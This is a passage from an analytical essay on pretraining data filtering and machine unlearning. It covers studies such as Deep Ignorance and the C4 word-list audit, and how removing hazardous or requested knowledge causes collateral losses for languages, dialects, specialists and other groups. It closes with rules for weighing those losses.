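The fullest public account of such a filter comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. They wanted language models without the knowledge that WMDP's biology questions test, and they went through five steps:

1. They had a language model pick technical terms out of 15,231 papers from WMDP's biology forget corpus. After dropping terms that occurred mainly in general biology papers, they had a list of 6,178.
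2. Any document with at least two of these terms went to a classifier, a small model that scored how likely the document was to be hazardous. They had trained it on 198,184 labeled documents.
3. They removed every document that scored above a threshold.
4. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on what was left, using as many tokens as for an unfiltered model.
5. They tested the filtered and unfiltered models on hazardous and general questions.

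The filtering added less than 1% to the computation. How much text it removed depended heavily on the third step. In the final stage of training, which uses higher-quality text, a threshold of 0.5 removed 2.02% of documents and a threshold of 0.0105 removed 4.96%. Filtering by the keyword list alone removed 9.36%.

The keyword list alone removed 8.42% of the 410 million documents in the main corpus. Also requiring a classifier score above 0.5 reduced this to 0.94%. If the classifier was right at that threshold, about eight in nine of the documents that the keyword list removed were harmless.

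### What a lower threshold costs

Suppose a corpus has a million documents, of which 1,000 are hazardous, 4,000 are harmless documents about virology, and the rest are about other things. The table is a confusion matrix that compares each document's true category with what the classifier does with it.

| Documents | Total | Removed at high threshold | Removed at low threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 1,000 | 700 | 980 |
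| Harmless, virology | 4,000 | 400 | 2,800 |
| Harmless, other | 995,000 | 600 | 7,000 |
| Harmless lost per hazardous caught | | 1.4 | 10 |

Lowering the threshold removes 280 more hazardous documents but also 8,800 more harmless ones, or about 31 harmless documents for each hazardous one. The whole corpus shrinks by only 1.1%, but it loses 70% of its harmless virology documents.

If the filter removes a share a of the harmless documents and a share b of the hazardous ones, and hazardous documents make up a share π of the corpus, then

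harmless documents lost per hazardous one caught = (a / b) · (1 − π) / π.

When hazardous documents are rare, halving their share of the corpus, π, roughly doubles the number of harmless documents removed for each hazardous one, even though the classifier is no worse. A classifier's score on a test set with many hazardous documents is therefore a poor guide to what it will do to a real corpus. In one test by O'Brien and colleagues, the keyword list flagged 98% of the hazardous documents, and 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. But more than a third of that test set was hazardous, and many of the harmless documents were biology papers or web pages that the list had already flagged. The percentage of flagged documents that are hazardous in the real corpus is unknown, because labeling enough of it would have been too much work.

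Still, Rathi and Radford (2026) make a reasonable argument for a low threshold in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They point out that such an aggressive filter removes nearly all of the hazardous text but only most of the harmless text close to it, so a large enough model could learn the harmless subject from what remains. Their experiments partly support this, though more aggressive filters also made their models worse at everything. The argument is presumably weakest for rare topics, such as virology in the example, which has 1,200 documents left.

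### What the C4 word list removed

A much cruder filter had already reduced the coverage of rare kinds of text in a training corpus. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) audited C4, a corpus of English web pages used to train several large models. C4's creators had discarded every page containing a word from a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions.

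The list reduced the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, a loss of 7.6%. Dodge and colleagues used a statistical model to classify each document by variety of English. The list had removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. African American English made up 0.07% of the remaining documents, which implies that the list removed about 185,000 such documents, less than 0.05% of the original corpus.

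The list also removed much text it wasn't meant to remove. In a sample of 100,000 removed documents, only 31% belonged to clusters of mainly sexual material, while other clusters were about medicine, law or politics. The list was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation, including some about same-sex marriage.

The dialect figures are rough because the statistical model was trained on tweets rather than web pages. The audit also counted documents without testing how well a model trained on C4 handled each dialect. Dodge and colleagues advised against filtering web text with word lists. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* is more careful, since it requires two technical terms to flag a document and can then pass that document to a classifier.

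### Which abilities the studies tested

O'Brien and colleagues tested models on WMDP's biology questions, leaving out those that other models could answer from the options alone. Filtering with the keyword list alone lowered accuracy from 43.0% to 35.4%, and having the classifier also review flagged documents in the final training stage lowered it to 34.0%. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the others, the same two filters lowered accuracy from 36.3% to 24.4% and 26.8% respectively, which is about the level of guessing.

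The strict filter lowered MMLU accuracy from 44.9% to 43.2%, while the gentler one left it at 44.8%. Three other tests covered common sense, everyday situations and predicting the last word of a passage. The average over all four tests was 56.1% for the unfiltered model, 55.5% with the strict filter and 57.9% with the gentler one. On this evidence, the gentler filter was the better choice because it removed about as much hazardous knowledge without measurable harm. The tests did not cover coding or conversation, and the models had no chat training.

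O'Brien and colleagues also reported one MMLU score for high-school and college biology and another for everything outside biology. They left virology and medical genetics out of both because these subjects overlap with WMDP. That is understandable, but it means that neither score would show the loss Li and colleagues noticed in their unlearned model. Rathi and Radford, who used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, included MMLU's virology questions in their test of what a model should lose, whereas Li and colleagues had counted them as knowledge to keep.

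In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) filtered material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the pretraining data. At a threshold of 0.939, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction because filtering removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points by which the unfiltered model beat guessing.

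They tested the remaining capabilities with MMLU, its chemistry and biology questions, prose, code and mathematics, and found no significant drop at that threshold. They did not separately test harmless knowledge close to the nuclear and radiological material, such as radiotherapy. They left for later work how easily fine-tuning would restore the removed knowledge.

Chen and colleagues had noticed that overly aggressive filters reduced performance in chemistry and biology first, so they compared how well three candidate filters preserved performance on questions in those subjects. This was a sensible precaution, and few unlearning papers include anything similar. But they then used the same questions as evidence that the chosen filter was harmless, which is weaker evidence than a test on new questions would have been.

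Their comparison also shows that a classifier's test score can be misleading. Their best classifier, a large model prompted with a description of harmful content, reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.96 on test documents written by versions of the same model. But when they added it as a second stage after a smaller classifier, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on hazardous questions than the model trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the model-written test documents.

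### Damage to the fields next door

Filtering out documents about one field can make a model worse at another, even if every document about the second field stays in the corpus. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained small models on English Wikipedia with and without its biology articles. The model trained without them was worse at predicting articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, although it had trained on those subjects as usual. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* would class this as a proper consequence of removing the data, but a user who asks about medicine still gets a worse answer. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved the question of whether filtering has large effects of this kind in realistic settings.

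Shilov and colleagues propose selective gradient masking as an alternative. It is essentially the training that Wybitul and colleagues used to separate biology from other subjects inside a model, except that after training, the developer sets the parameters reserved for biology to zero.

The masked model was compared with two filtered models. The weak filter removed only biology articles, while the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. The masked model was worse at biology than either filtered model. On the neighboring subjects, it did better than the strictly filtered model but worse than the weakly filtered one. It was also slightly worse at general knowledge than an unfiltered model, a loss about equal to that from training the unfiltered model with 5% less computing power.

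Masking also handles mislabeled documents better. In a separate experiment, the goal was to remove Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories, but a fifth of the Spanish text was unlabeled. The model learned about as much from those 144 million tokens as an ordinary model would have from one million. Once the reserved parameters have begun to specialize in Spanish, unlabeled Spanish text mostly updates them too.

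These results measure how well the models predict text. Shilov and colleagues did not test them on answering questions, because models with 254 million parameters are too small for most such tests.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used larger models to measure how much removing medical knowledge damages a neighboring field, biology. Their filter removed documents, starting with the most medical, until a fifth of all tokens were gone. The table covers models with about a billion parameters. The first three columns show how much the loss on correct answers rose compared with an unfiltered model. The last shows how many tokens of medical papers it took to bring the model's loss on such papers back to the unfiltered level.

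| Method | Medicine | Biology | General | Tokens to undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.10 million |
| Filtering tokens | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.16 | 0.15 million |
| Filtering documents with suppression | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 2.09 million |

Plain filtering hardly changed the general score but clearly damaged biology. The second row uses Rathi and Radford's method, which hides individual medical words and phrases and keeps the rest of the document. In their experiments, this damaged biology less than filtering whole documents did when both methods removed the same amount of medical knowledge. The table doesn't show that advantage, since both methods damaged biology about a third as much as medicine. But this isn't a direct test, because the two methods removed different amounts of medical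 knowledge here.

The last row is Glarou and Jaggi's method, which interrupts ordinary training every 50 steps for one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. It harmed biology more than plain filtering did, but the harm to biology was much smaller relative to the harm to medicine. The filter removed a fifth of the corpus, far more than the filters in *Deep Ignorance* did, so the size of the biology loss may not apply to narrower subjects.

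### A list that outsiders rarely see

Filtering makes it easier than unlearning does to find out what went missing, because a developer can keep the removed documents and read them. Ko and colleagues had to search an unlearned model for knowledge holes.

O'Brien and colleagues published random samples from their gentler filter. It had removed a review of the causes of Crohn's disease, an encyclopedia entry on combining antibiotics, a page about a college basketball tournament that COVID-19 cut short, a news report on oil prices, and a programmer's question about protecting software from copying. They concluded that the filter probably had a high rate of false positives.

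A developer who knows which documents were removed still doesn't know what the model cannot do. Other documents may contain the same facts, and the damage to medicine on Wikipedia came from removing articles about something else. To measure a loss directly, a developer has to train a second model without the filter, as all of these studies did. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, excluded viral genomes from its training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without that filter.

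Outsiders usually can't read the documents that a filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models but withheld the removed documents as a precaution. Chen and colleagues do not say how much text their filter removed. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful content, but that none gave precise details of what they had removed, how, or how much.

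The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is only a little more specific. It describes removing duplicates, sexual and similar content, and unneeded personal data from a language model's training corpus. It leaves filters for particular harms to future versions, and its section on safety filtering gives no counts.

### How hard it is to put knowledge back

Filtering appeals to safety researchers mainly because it is hard to reverse. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology papers, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning on 13 million tokens of biology text undid the unlearning method RMU, while undoing the weak filtering took 85 million.

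How durable filtering looks depends a good deal on what counts as recovery. Glarou and Jaggi's figure of 0.10 million tokens seems to contradict the evidence that filtering is durable. But their target was the score on medical papers of an unfiltered model trained on educational web pages, so a filtered model could probably get most of the way there just by learning how such papers are written.

Harmless knowledge that the filter removed by mistake is just as hard to restore. CURaTE refuses questions that resemble a stored request, so its operator can restore an answer by deleting that request. After filtering, the developer has to train the model on the missing documents. Rathi and Radford expect this to be reasonably efficient for a developer, though it would still take an attacker substantial resources. With selective gradient masking, the developer can keep a copy of the model from before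 the deletion and offer it to trusted users such as medical researchers.

Users can also supply some of the missing knowledge in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included a paper's abstract, their filtered models answered questions about it well. Models treated with circuit breaking, which scrambles a trained model's activations on hazardous text, did not. A virology student could therefore get help with a textbook chapter by pasting it into a filtered model, but someone with a dangerous protocol could get help with it in the same way.

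## Which users bear the unmeasured losses

The virology student is hypothetical. Researchers have measured which questions a model answers worse after unlearning, editing or filtering, but no published study appears to have followed real users of such a model to find out who asked those questions and how they managed without an answer. Claims that a particular group loses out are therefore inferences, some much better supported than others.

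### From a missing test to a harmed user

Suppose a group of users g asks a share q_g(t) of its questions about topic t. Let d_g(t) be the fall in accuracy when members of the group ask about that topic in their own language and their own words. The group's average loss is

loss_g = Σ q_g(t) · d_g(t), summed over all topics t.

A utility benchmark computes a similar sum, but it uses its own mix of topics, and its exam questions are usually in English. If accuracy on virology falls by 30 points and nothing else changes, a student who asks half of their questions about virology sees accuracy fall by 15 points on average, while the overall MMLU score falls by only about 0.35 points.

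Evidence about a group's loss comes in three grades.

| Evidence | What researchers measured | What remains a guess |
|---|---|---|
| Loss for a group | Performance on the group's own language, dialect or pictures | How often its members need this, and what a failure costs them |
| Loss on a topic | Performance on questions about the topic | Also who depends on the topic |
| Conjecture | Nothing, because no test covers the case | Also whether the model lost anything |

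If no test covers the knowledge a group of users relies on, a loss to that group is only a conjecture, because the model may have kept the knowledge. Even when a loss is measured, it is measured on test items meant to represent the group, which doesn't directly show how its members are affected.

### Speakers of other languages

Languages offer some of the clearest evidence about groups of users, because a question in Farsi nearly always comes from a Farsi speaker. In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) translated TOFU into nine more languages and fine-tuned Aya-Expanse-8B, an open multilingual model, on all ten versions. They then made the model forget two invented authors in one language at a time. To look for side effects, they measured how much perplexity rose on 500 sentences of ordinary web text in each of the ten languages. In the table, class 5 languages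 have the most text available for training.

| Language of unlearning | Resource class | Average rise over ten languages | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 0.55 | 0.71 (Indonesian) |
| Russian | 4 | 0.73 | 1.12 (Russian) |
| Indonesian | 3 | 0.82 | 1.45 (Indonesian) |
| Hebrew | 3 | 0.88 | 1.44 (Hebrew) |
| Korean | 4 | 0.88 | 1.09 (Japanese) |
| French | 5 | 1.02 | 1.33 (Indonesian) |
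| Arabic | 5 | 1.14 | 1.43 (Arabic) |
| Japanese | 5 | 1.19 | 1.77 (Japanese) |
| Hindi | 3 | 1.25 | 1.56 (Farsi) |
| Farsi | 4 | 1.44 | 2.57 (Farsi) |

Unlearning in Farsi caused, on average, over two and a half times as much damage as unlearning in English, and the damage was greatest on Farsi text. If an operator unlearned in the language of each request, granting a Farsi speaker's request would probably degrade the model more for other users than granting an English speaker's.

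Farashah and colleagues attribute the difference largely to resources, arguing that a model represents a language less robustly when it has seen less of it. Their figures don't support this as a general rule, and English looks like an exception rather than one end of a trend. The average rise is about 1.0 in each of the three resource classes, and Farsi did much more damage than Indonesian and Hebrew, although it ranks above both in resources.

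The results differ for retained facts. Under gradient difference (gradient ascent with an ordinary retain loss), unlearning in English lowered the probability of correct answers about the other authors by 24 points in English and by 5 to 10 points in the other languages. Unlearning in Farsi lowered it by 24 points in Farsi and by 6 to 10 in the others. On this measure, the loss is largest in the language used for unlearning, and Farsi speakers are no worse off than English speakers. A researcher who unlearned and tested only in English would have seen the largest loss but missed the smaller ones in other languages.

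With NPO, retained facts barely changed in any language, but the model also forgot less. After unlearning in English, the English answers it was meant to forget still had a probability of 0.25, compared with 0.09 in a model trained without them and zero under gradient difference.

In another experiment, Farashah and colleagues used unlearning to stop the model from choosing stereotyped answers, such as that a wealthy person is South Korean. They used TruthfulQA for the retain loss. Perplexity on Japanese text rose markedly whichever language they unlearned in. The model's answers in Japanese also became much more neutral, so Japanese speakers may have received more of both the benefit and the damage.

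### Unlearning in every language at once

A fact removed in one language often remains available in another, so an operator might try to remove it in all of them. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, built a benchmark covering 174 combinations of language and script. To test this approach, they used nine models, each fine-tuned on the same facts in six languages. They unlearned with SimNPO in one, three or all six languages and stopped at the same level of forgetting in the languages used.

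| Languages used for unlearning | Answers revealing the whole forgotten fact | Gibberish answers to forget questions | Fall in probability of retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 0.553 | 0.031 | 0.129 |
| Best set of three | 0.196 | 0.129 | 0.105 |
| All six | 0.137 | 0.169 | 0.130 |

Unlearning in all the languages damaged retained facts by 0.001 more than unlearning in English alone, a difference too small to be evidence that adding languages does more damage. Skow and colleagues write that it increases the damage, but this holds only against the best set of three languages, which they had picked partly for how well it kept those facts.

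Gibberish increased more than fivefold in answers to questions about the facts the model was supposed to forget. A plain refusal would be better for users, but this is not a loss of knowledge that anyone meant to keep. The figures are also averages over six languages, so they can't show whether speakers of Hausa or Nepali, which were in one of the language sets, lost more than speakers of English.

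Another experiment by Skow and colleagues suggests that measuring probabilities can fail to reveal damage a reader would notice. They tested COVER, their method for choosing which languages to unlearn in, on news articles that people had translated into eight languages, including Swahili and Bengali. With an Aya model, COVER did slightly less damage to the probability of retained text than an average choice of languages did. But the text the model wrote for retained articles scored 5.6 points lower on chrF++, which measures overlap with the original in characters and words on a 100-point scale.

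Even a multilingual study can leave out a group of speakers. Skow and colleagues scored written answers about retained facts in six languages, but they left Arabic out of that score for two of the three model families. Whether Arabic speakers lost anything with those models is unknown.

### What English-only work hides

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning*, found a failure that can look like success on a forgetting score. They trained two open models on facts about 40 invented people in English, German, Chinese, Russian and Korean until both had memorized nearly all of them. They then used only English data to make the models unlearn the facts about some of these people.

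After this, one of the models, Qwen2-7B, answered in Chinese almost regardless of the language of the question. Its forgetting scores in the other four languages were a perfect zero because no Chinese sentence matches an English or Korean reference answer, even though its answers could still contain the facts. When asked about people it was meant to remember, it gave exact answers to 86% of questions in Chinese and at most 1% in any other language.

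Korean and English speakers using this model would both have lost nearly everything, so an English test of the retained facts would have caught the problem. A multiple-choice test might have missed it, because an answer of "B" doesn't show which language the model would have used to explain it. The other model, Llama 2, was trained on much less text in other languages and showed almost none of this confusion. The heavy memorization also makes the experiment an extreme case, so it shows that the problem can occur without indicating how common it is.

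English-only testing can also mislead the person who asked for the removal. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) translated TOFU into Chinese, Hindi, Italian and Spanish and found that most methods failed to remove facts outside the language of unlearning, even where utility stayed high. In Skow and colleagues' larger benchmark, RMU met its target in the language of unlearning, but only 18% of the other languages tested reached 90% removal. Somebody could be told in good faith that a model no longer outputs their address when it still does in response to a question in Russian.

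Lizzo and Heck found worse utility in Chinese and Hindi than in the languages with Latin script. They measured utility relative to each model's utility before unlearning, so a weaker starting point does not explain the difference.

How unlearning hazardous knowledge affects other languages is still mostly conjecture. WMDP, Wikitext and MMLU are all in English, so RMU's published scores don't measure how well the model answers a student who asks about vaccines in Hindi. Nobody seems to have checked how far a retain loss on English articles preserves the model's answers in Hindi.

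### Forgetting a category of people

With labeled photographs, researchers can measure losses by age and gender. *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning* (Haruna, Dauda and colleagues, 2026) used CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to sort 19,962 photographs of celebrities into young women, young men, old women and old men. Each of the four groups had a description, such as "a photo of a young woman", and CLIP assigned each photograph to the group whose description had the vector closest to the photograph's.

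They then tried to make CLIP forget young women. Prompt erasure deletes the vector for that description. Prompt reweighting mixes some of that vector into the other three descriptions before deleting it. The refusal vector method finds the direction that separates young women from everybody else and removes it from every picture. The table gives changes in accuracy, in percentage points, for one version of CLIP.

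| Method | Young women (to forget) | Young men | Old women | Old men | Average of the three kept groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt erasure | −98.8 | +0.9 | +71.2 | 0.0 | 54.5% → 78.6% |
| Prompt reweighting | −98.8 | −14.1 | +70.0 | +28.8 | 54.5% → 82.8% |
| Refusal vector | −34.5 | −29.9 | +0.1 | −34.5 | 54.5% → 33.1% |

The large gain for old women is misleading. The published scores imply that the original model labeled only about 26% of them correctly, presumably because it mistook many of the rest for young women. With the "young woman" label gone, the model labeled nearly all of them "old woman", but it also gave that label to photographs of young women, who outnumber old women by more than five to one. If almost every young woman received the label, only about 15% of the photographs with it would show an old woman. Accuracy for each group doesn't reflect this because it measures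 only how many old women get the right label, not how many other people get it too.

Among the groups meant to be kept, young men had the clearest loss. Across three versions of CLIP, their accuracy dropped by 14 to 26 points with prompt reweighting and by 28 to 39 points with the refusal vector. On the version in the table, reweighting gave the best average for the kept groups, so a researcher who chose a method by that average would have picked one that made CLIP markedly worse at recognizing young men.

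Haruna and colleagues attribute the pattern to how similarly the model represents the groups. Its average representation of young women has a cosine similarity of 0.945 with that of old women and 0.885 with that of young men, so it tends to assign photographs that lose their label to the other group of women.

The study measured a loss for a group, but in a narrow setting. It used one dataset and one category to forget, and none of its methods retrains the model. It also removed a label, whereas most unlearning requests concern facts about individuals. The study is good evidence that averages over groups can hide who loses, but weak evidence about what a chatbot would do.

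### When most requests come from one group

Some groups of people may ask for deletion more often than others. Orsingher, De Min and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Under Imbalance*, cite research linking attitudes to privacy with income, education and place of residence. They built a benchmark of 4,000 invented people with computer-generated faces, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. They trained two models that take both images and text on facts about half of these people, and used the other half to test how the models respond to people they had not been trained on.

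In one experiment, the forget set was half of all the right-wing men. Orsingher and colleagues then compared how the models assigned political views to men and women the models had never seen. The researchers had assigned politics independently of gender, so the gap between men and women should be near zero. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it was 4.25 points before any removal and 30.42 after retraining without the removed men. When poorer adults made the removal requests, retraining raised the gap between age groups from 4.35 to 17.65 points. The effect was somewhat smaller in the second model, Idefics3-8B.

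Removing half of the right-wing men from the dataset leaves data that link being male with other political views, and the model learns that link.

This extra bias does not count as collateral damage when the standard is a retrained model. Yet it affects people who made no request and whose data were never in the model. Orsingher and colleagues address this in their overall score by judging forgetting against the retrained model and fairness against a gap of zero. That seems right to me, and it implies that matching the retrained model should not always be the goal.

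Most of the unlearning methods they tested produced a smaller gap than retraining did, partly because those methods forgot less. Their own method reduced the gap for right-wing men on Qwen2.5-VL to 0.18, but that model still gave 35% of the answers it was meant to forget, compared with 17% for the retrained model.

Because the retain data covered only invented people, unlearning would have made the model worse for a broader group of users. On MME, a general test of questions about images, the perception score fell from 1,462 to 1,249 with the proposed method and to 855 with gradient difference.

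### Dialects and mentions of identity

An older example is detoxifying language models, which removes a way of speaking instead of a body of facts. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) used automatic measures and human raters to judge how well detoxified models continued text in different dialects and text mentioning different groups of people. The models had become less useful for African American English and for text that mentions minority identities.

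Xu and colleagues trace this to the datasets used to define toxicity, in which certain dialect features and identity terms happened to appear with toxic labels. The methods therefore suppressed those features and terms along with the toxicity. C4's word-list filter was cruder but had a similar flaw, removing African American English at several times the rate of White-aligned English.

Unlearning could go wrong in the same way, because a forget set also defines its target by example. In the toxicity classifier that Cheng and colleagues corrected, an existing unlearning method damaged the classification of harmless sentences about LGBTQ people far more than that of other text. This damage was measured in a classifier, on text about a group rather than text written by its members. We can only conjecture whether a current chatbot that has unlearned virology or a novelist works less well for people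 who write to it in African American English. The 2021 experiment would be easy to repeat on such a model.

### People who ask about rare things

Knowledge that appears in few documents seems especially easy to lose. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) provide relevant evidence in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, though they studied a slightly different question.

Researchers trained small models on 10,000 invented biographies and showed a sixth of them ten times as often as the rest. They then made the models forget questions and answers about either the frequent or the infrequent people. In both cases, the models stopped answering the questions. But when asked to complete a biography, they lost about 20 points more accuracy on the infrequent people. The researchers found the same pattern in OLMo-7B, an open model whose training corpus anyone can search. They counted how often the two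 names in a fact, such as a country's capital or a book's author, appear close together in the corpus, and found that rarer facts were easier to remove.

For deletion requests, this is fairly good news, since private people usually appear in few documents. Krishnan and colleagues do not show that models also lose rare facts more easily by accident, because they varied the frequency of the facts to be forgotten but did not split their utility scores by the frequency of the facts to be kept. A fact that is easy to erase when training targets it could still survive when training targets other facts.

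They could have settled the matter with their small models by unlearning some of the infrequent people, then comparing the damage to the frequent people with the damage to the remaining infrequent people.

Sara Hooker and colleagues found in 2019 and 2020 that compressing an image classifier by deleting many of its parameters could leave its overall accuracy almost unchanged while increasing errors on unusual pictures and underrepresented groups. This is a reason to test unlearned models for the same pattern, but the results may not carry over, because unlearning uses a forget set to direct the damage toward a subject and compression does not.

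Krishnan and colleagues found a loss that could affect nearly every user. In OLMo, scores on a shortened version of MMLU did not decline in any experiment, but scores on written answers fell as unlearning went on. Similarly, in the small models, accuracy on people whom nobody had tried to remove fell by 25% when the models answered questions but by only 10% when they completed biographies. Most people use a chatbot by asking it questions and reading its answers, so a test based on the probabilities of fixed options may understate what they lose.

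### Specialists next to a hazardous field

Several unlearning methods cause large losses on boundary questions in biology and on MMLU's questions about virology and computer security. Hospital microbiologists, vaccine developers and security engineers plausibly ask about these topics more than other users do. Nobody has measured how much more, or given a group of specialists an unlearned model and recorded what happened.

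*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) gives a reason to expect such losses. Unlearning the fact that Paris is the capital of France also disrupted a model's recall of other facts, especially similar-looking ones. These facts had nearly the same activations, so an update computed from one affected the others. The paper describes similar damage to harmless biology as likely, but this is a prediction, not a measurement.

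How a model fails probably matters as much as how often. A virologist who gets gibberish will notice and look elsewhere, but a nurse or a first-year student who gets a fluent wrong answer may believe it. Both failures lower an accuracy score equally. People with good libraries and expert colleagues also lose less when a model fails, so the specialists nearest the removed subject may not be the ones who suffer most. All of this is conjecture, but a study with real users could test it.

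A user can also belong to more than one affected group. A microbiologist who works in Hindi could face both the damage to the model's knowledge of microbiology and the damage to its Hindi. The boundary questions exist only in English, so neither their results nor the multilingual studies show whether the two losses add up, overlap or make each other worse.

### People who resemble someone the model forgot

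Removing one person's data from a model can worsen its answers about similar people. The loss may affect the user who asks, the person asked about, or both. A dentist who wants new patients might mind if a chatbot gets their specialty wrong, while a private citizen might be glad that it can't answer questions about them.

Chang and Lee found large losses for people in the same profession as the forgotten person or linked to them on Wikipedia, but these were public figures. The size of the loss for an ordinary colleague of an ordinary person is unknown.

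Two people with the same name make a harder case, and no test mentioned so far includes such a pair. Hwang and colleagues, for instance, gave all 40 of their invented people different names. The closest evidence is that unlearning the Challenger disaster also damaged some answers about other things called Challenger. A filter that refuses any question containing a forgotten name would also refuse questions about anyone else with that name.

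Researchers could test this with a small change to TOFU. They would invent pairs of authors who share a full name, a surname, an employer or nothing, then make the model unlearn one author from each pair and question it about the other. Comparing its answers with those of a model retrained without the unlearned authors would show how much of the loss was collateral.

Better tests cannot solve the problem that arises when one document contains information about two people. Suppose a man asks a company to remove a news report about his bankruptcy, and the report is also the only document that mentions his business partner's later success. A model retrained without the report would also lack this information about the partner. If unlearning is judged by how closely it matches the retrained model, losing the information counts as correct, even though the partner never asked for its removal.

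## Who should choose what is protected, and by what rule

More accurate measurements would not settle whether the bankrupt man or his business partner should come first. Any removal can raise that kind of conflict, usually among far more people. Somebody has to decide which knowledge to protect, and judging the whole model requires a rule for combining different groups' losses. These questions are separate, since a developer deciding alone could put the worst-off users first and a public vote could favor the average user.

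### Combining the losses

Suppose a model has three groups of users, and two methods remove the same amount of hazardous knowledge from it. The table gives invented losses, in points of accuracy on each group's own questions.

| Group | Share of users | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| General users | 90% | 1 | 3 |
| Biology students | 9% | 5 | 4 |
| Virologists | 1% | 50 | 6 |

Weighting each group by its share of users gives these average losses:

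X: 0.90 × 1 + 0.09 × 5 + 0.01 × 50 = 1.85
Y: 0.90 × 3 + 0.09 × 4 + 0.01 × 6 = 3.12

X is better by this rule, but Y is better by the worst-group rule, which depends only on the largest loss. No group loses more than 6 points under Y.

Most papers report an average over benchmark questions rather than either figure. This average weights each group by the number of questions that concern it. If each group had the same number of questions, the average loss would be 18.7 points for X and 4.3 for Y. If there were no questions for virologists and ten times as many for general users as for students, it would be 1.4 for X and 3.1 for Y. Whoever assembles the benchmark can therefore reverse the ranking of X and Y by changing the mix of questions. Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022) criticize machine-learning benchmarks in general for weighting all items equally, which emphasizes the most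 common kinds of data.

Weighting by use seems fairer, but it needs a definition of use. If each virologist asks five times as many questions as anyone else, weighting by questions instead of people gives an average loss of 3.70 for X and 3.23 for Y, and Y becomes the better method. Choosing the method with the lowest use-weighted loss minimizes the number of failed answers, which is the main argument for this approach. The main objection is that failures may do more harm when they fall on the same people. A general user may not notice a loss of 3 points, while a loss of 50 could make the model useless to a virologist.

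The worst-group rule protects the virologists but doesn't account for how many other people are worse off as a result. Under this rule, a method that lowered every group's score by 5.9 points would rank above Y, even though the average loss would nearly double. The rule is also sensitive to noise. If none of 20 groups lost anything, but each group's measured loss has a standard error of 5 points, the largest measured loss will average about 9 points.

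There are rules in between. If w_g is a group's share of use and ℓ_g its loss, one family of them is

(Σ w_g · ℓ_g^p)^(1/p), summed over all groups g.

With p = 1 this is the weighted average, and as p grows it approaches the largest loss. In the example, X is better when p is below about 1.5, and Y is better when it is above. It would be hard to explain to the public why p should be 1.6 rather than 1.4.

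A cap on each group's loss is easier to explain. The developer rules out any method that lowers a group's score by more than, say, 10 points, then picks the remaining method with the lowest average loss. This excludes X, and anyone can dispute the figure of 10. A cap is probably the best default, as long as developers compare methods at the same level of forgetting.

### Whether "utility" is one thing

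All these rules need a loss for each group, but unlearning papers usually report a single "utility" score. Social scientists would call utility a construct, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) defines as a theoretical quantity that nobody can measure directly. Two tests of the same construct should agree with each other (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of something else (discriminant validity).

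The results for the five unlearned Zephyr-7B models in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* fail both conditions. Across these models, accuracy on the biology boundary questions correlates at only 0.11 with MMLU accuracy, although both are meant to show what the model has kept. It correlates at 0.97 with accuracy on the hazardous questions. Five models is a very small sample, and one of them, SimNPO, strongly influences both correlations. Still, these results are a good reason not to treat MMLU and boundary questions as two measures of one "utility".

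This problem is common. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks. Of the benchmarks that defined what they measured, 47.8% used a contested definition. Readily available data supplied all the questions in 12.3% of benchmarks and some of the questions in another 27.0%. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

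Under their checklist, benchmark designers should state what they leave out, measure the parts of a composite ability separately, and sample questions representatively. For unlearning, this would mean separate scores for general knowledge, knowledge near the removed subject, and the ability to use facts in the prompt. But designers can't use the checklist to determine which parts matter most, and someone must still decide whose questions the sample should represent.

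### The candidates

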